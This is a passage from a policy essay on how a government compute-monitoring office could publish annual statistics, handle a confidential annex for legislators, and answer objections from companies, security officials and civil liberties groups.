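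Short case summaries can explain what the totals leave out. One of the five closed inquiries might appear like this:

> A company left one data centre out of two reports because its staff thought a business partner would declare it. The office required corrected reports and closed the inquiry without a penalty. It has since added a question about jointly owned sites to the reporting form.

This invented summary shows why an inquiry ended without a penalty and what the office learned from it. It omits the site's size and location and how officials discovered it. If only one of the 12 companies has a jointly owned site, the summary would still identify that company, so the office would have to withhold the summary or describe the mistake more generally. Readers should also know how the office chose its cases, since officials will be tempted to pick the ones that make them look good.

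A confidential annex would give legislators the withheld figures, the exact totals behind the bands and the names of the companies under inquiry. If its rows matched those in the public table, legislators could quickly see what the office had withheld. They also need permission to say publicly whether the annex contradicts the public report, without revealing what the annex contains. Otherwise they could be in the same position as the US senators who could read about the March 2026 surveillance ruling but could not explain its contents to voters.

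The office should also tell the public how much its conclusions depend on the annex. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, is a good model. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

### Companies' objections

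Companies are likely to argue that publication would help their competitors. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a strong reason to protect research methods but a weak one for withholding the number of late reports or record requests. It applies better to chip holdings, so the office publishes those only as a wide range.

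The European Commission accepted a much broader version of the argument. Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon and Google, proposed identical wording to make every data centre's figures confidential. Schmidt and Joyner found that the Commission adopted it almost word for word. According to their sources, Commission officials feared that operators would stop reporting if the public could see each site's figures. The 36% reporting rate suggests that confidentiality alone doesn't make companies comply, although the rate might have been lower without it. The Compute Office would need to penalise missing reports whatever it published.

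Some companies have decided that the benefits of publishing outweigh the drawbacks. In November 2026 OpenAI released internal figures on how well its models predict text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. The release is only modest evidence for compulsory publication, because OpenAI could choose which figures to release and when.

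A harder objection is that a count of inquiries casts suspicion on all 12 companies. Seven inquiries in such a small industry could worry investors, even if most turned out to concern paperwork. The office can reduce this harm, but not eliminate it, by publishing how many closed inquiries found no breach. Withholding the count would let the public believe there were no inquiries, which would be worse if the office had stopped opening them.

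### Security officials' objections

A foreign government can already learn a lot about a country's compute from public sources. Epoch AI tracks 96 of the largest AI data centres, and AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* shows their locations. Security officials may still not want to reveal how much compute the country has, but publishing a range of 2 to 4 million chips for the whole country would add very little to what is already public.

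An official figure is more credible than an outside estimate, so it could confirm a foreign government's guess. If the country had secret military data centres, the office would have to leave them out of the total every year and say that it covers only civilian compute.

Officials could also object that someone might identify companies by combining the figures with information the office hasn't thought of. The office can't rule that out, but it can ask a specialist who didn't work on the report to try to identify companies from the draft. If the specialist succeeds, the office should widen a band or delay a figure before it considers withholding the whole table.

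### Civil liberties groups' objections

Civil liberties groups may think a table of totals is far too little. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) argues that private disclosures alone can't create the trust and accountability that public transparency makes possible. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* criticises the European clause because it was meant to keep individual data centres' figures secret even from people who formally request them. Kristina Irion, an information law scholar at the University of Amsterdam, told Schmidt and Joyner that officials should decide case by case what deserves protection.

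Irion's approach would also suit the Compute Office. The office should publish at least a yearly table, and anyone should still be able to request more. A company's chip purchases from ten years ago, for example, may no longer deserve any protection.

Customers also can't learn from the table whether officials obtained their records. If a cloud provider's 12,400 customers never learn about the request, none of them can challenge it. The government would need a separate rule that customers receive notice once notifying them would no longer harm an inquiry. For a routine check, that could be almost immediately.

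Some critics will object to the monitoring itself. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) doubts that monitoring what cloud users do would be legally or commercially viable on the scale required. Publishing statistics doesn't make excessive monitoring acceptable, and could even make it look more respectable. But critics could much more easily argue that the office had gone too far if the statistics showed that the number of affected customers had risen from 300 to 12,700 in a year.

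### Who signs, and what happens if the report is late

The head of the Compute Office should sign the report, because that person can order staff to fix the records. CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* opens with a message from Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official in charge of investment security. A signature has more effect if it carries legal risk. Dean and Larsen expect that chief executives and boards would check their companies' compute disclosures carefully if they could be held liable for false ones, and the same should be true of a regulator.

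The head of the office would certify that the figures include every action staff logged, that the report lists all known gaps, and that nobody withheld a figure to avoid embarrassment. Because the head can't be the only person to vouch for this, an independent inspector with access to the office's files should sign a separate statement listing the records they checked and the number of unlogged actions they found. If the head and the inspector disagree about a figure, the office should print both versions.

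The law should set a fixed publication date and an automatic penalty for missing it. The US government faced no immediate penalty for missing the 2026 deadline on the surveillance ruling. The law could, for example, suspend the office's power to send record requests until it publishes. That would put pressure on an overzealous regulator, but an inactive one might welcome the suspension, and a company under investigation would benefit from any publication delay it could cause.

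Giving the inspector the power to publish instead would be safer. The office would send the inspector a draft by March 1. If the office had published nothing by April 1, the inspector would have two weeks to release every figure that passed both tests, along with the office's explanation for the delay or a note that it had given none. If the office never sent a draft, the inspector would publish whatever counts could be taken from the office's own logs. If a company reported late, the office would still publish on schedule and state, for example, that it had received 23 of 24 reports.
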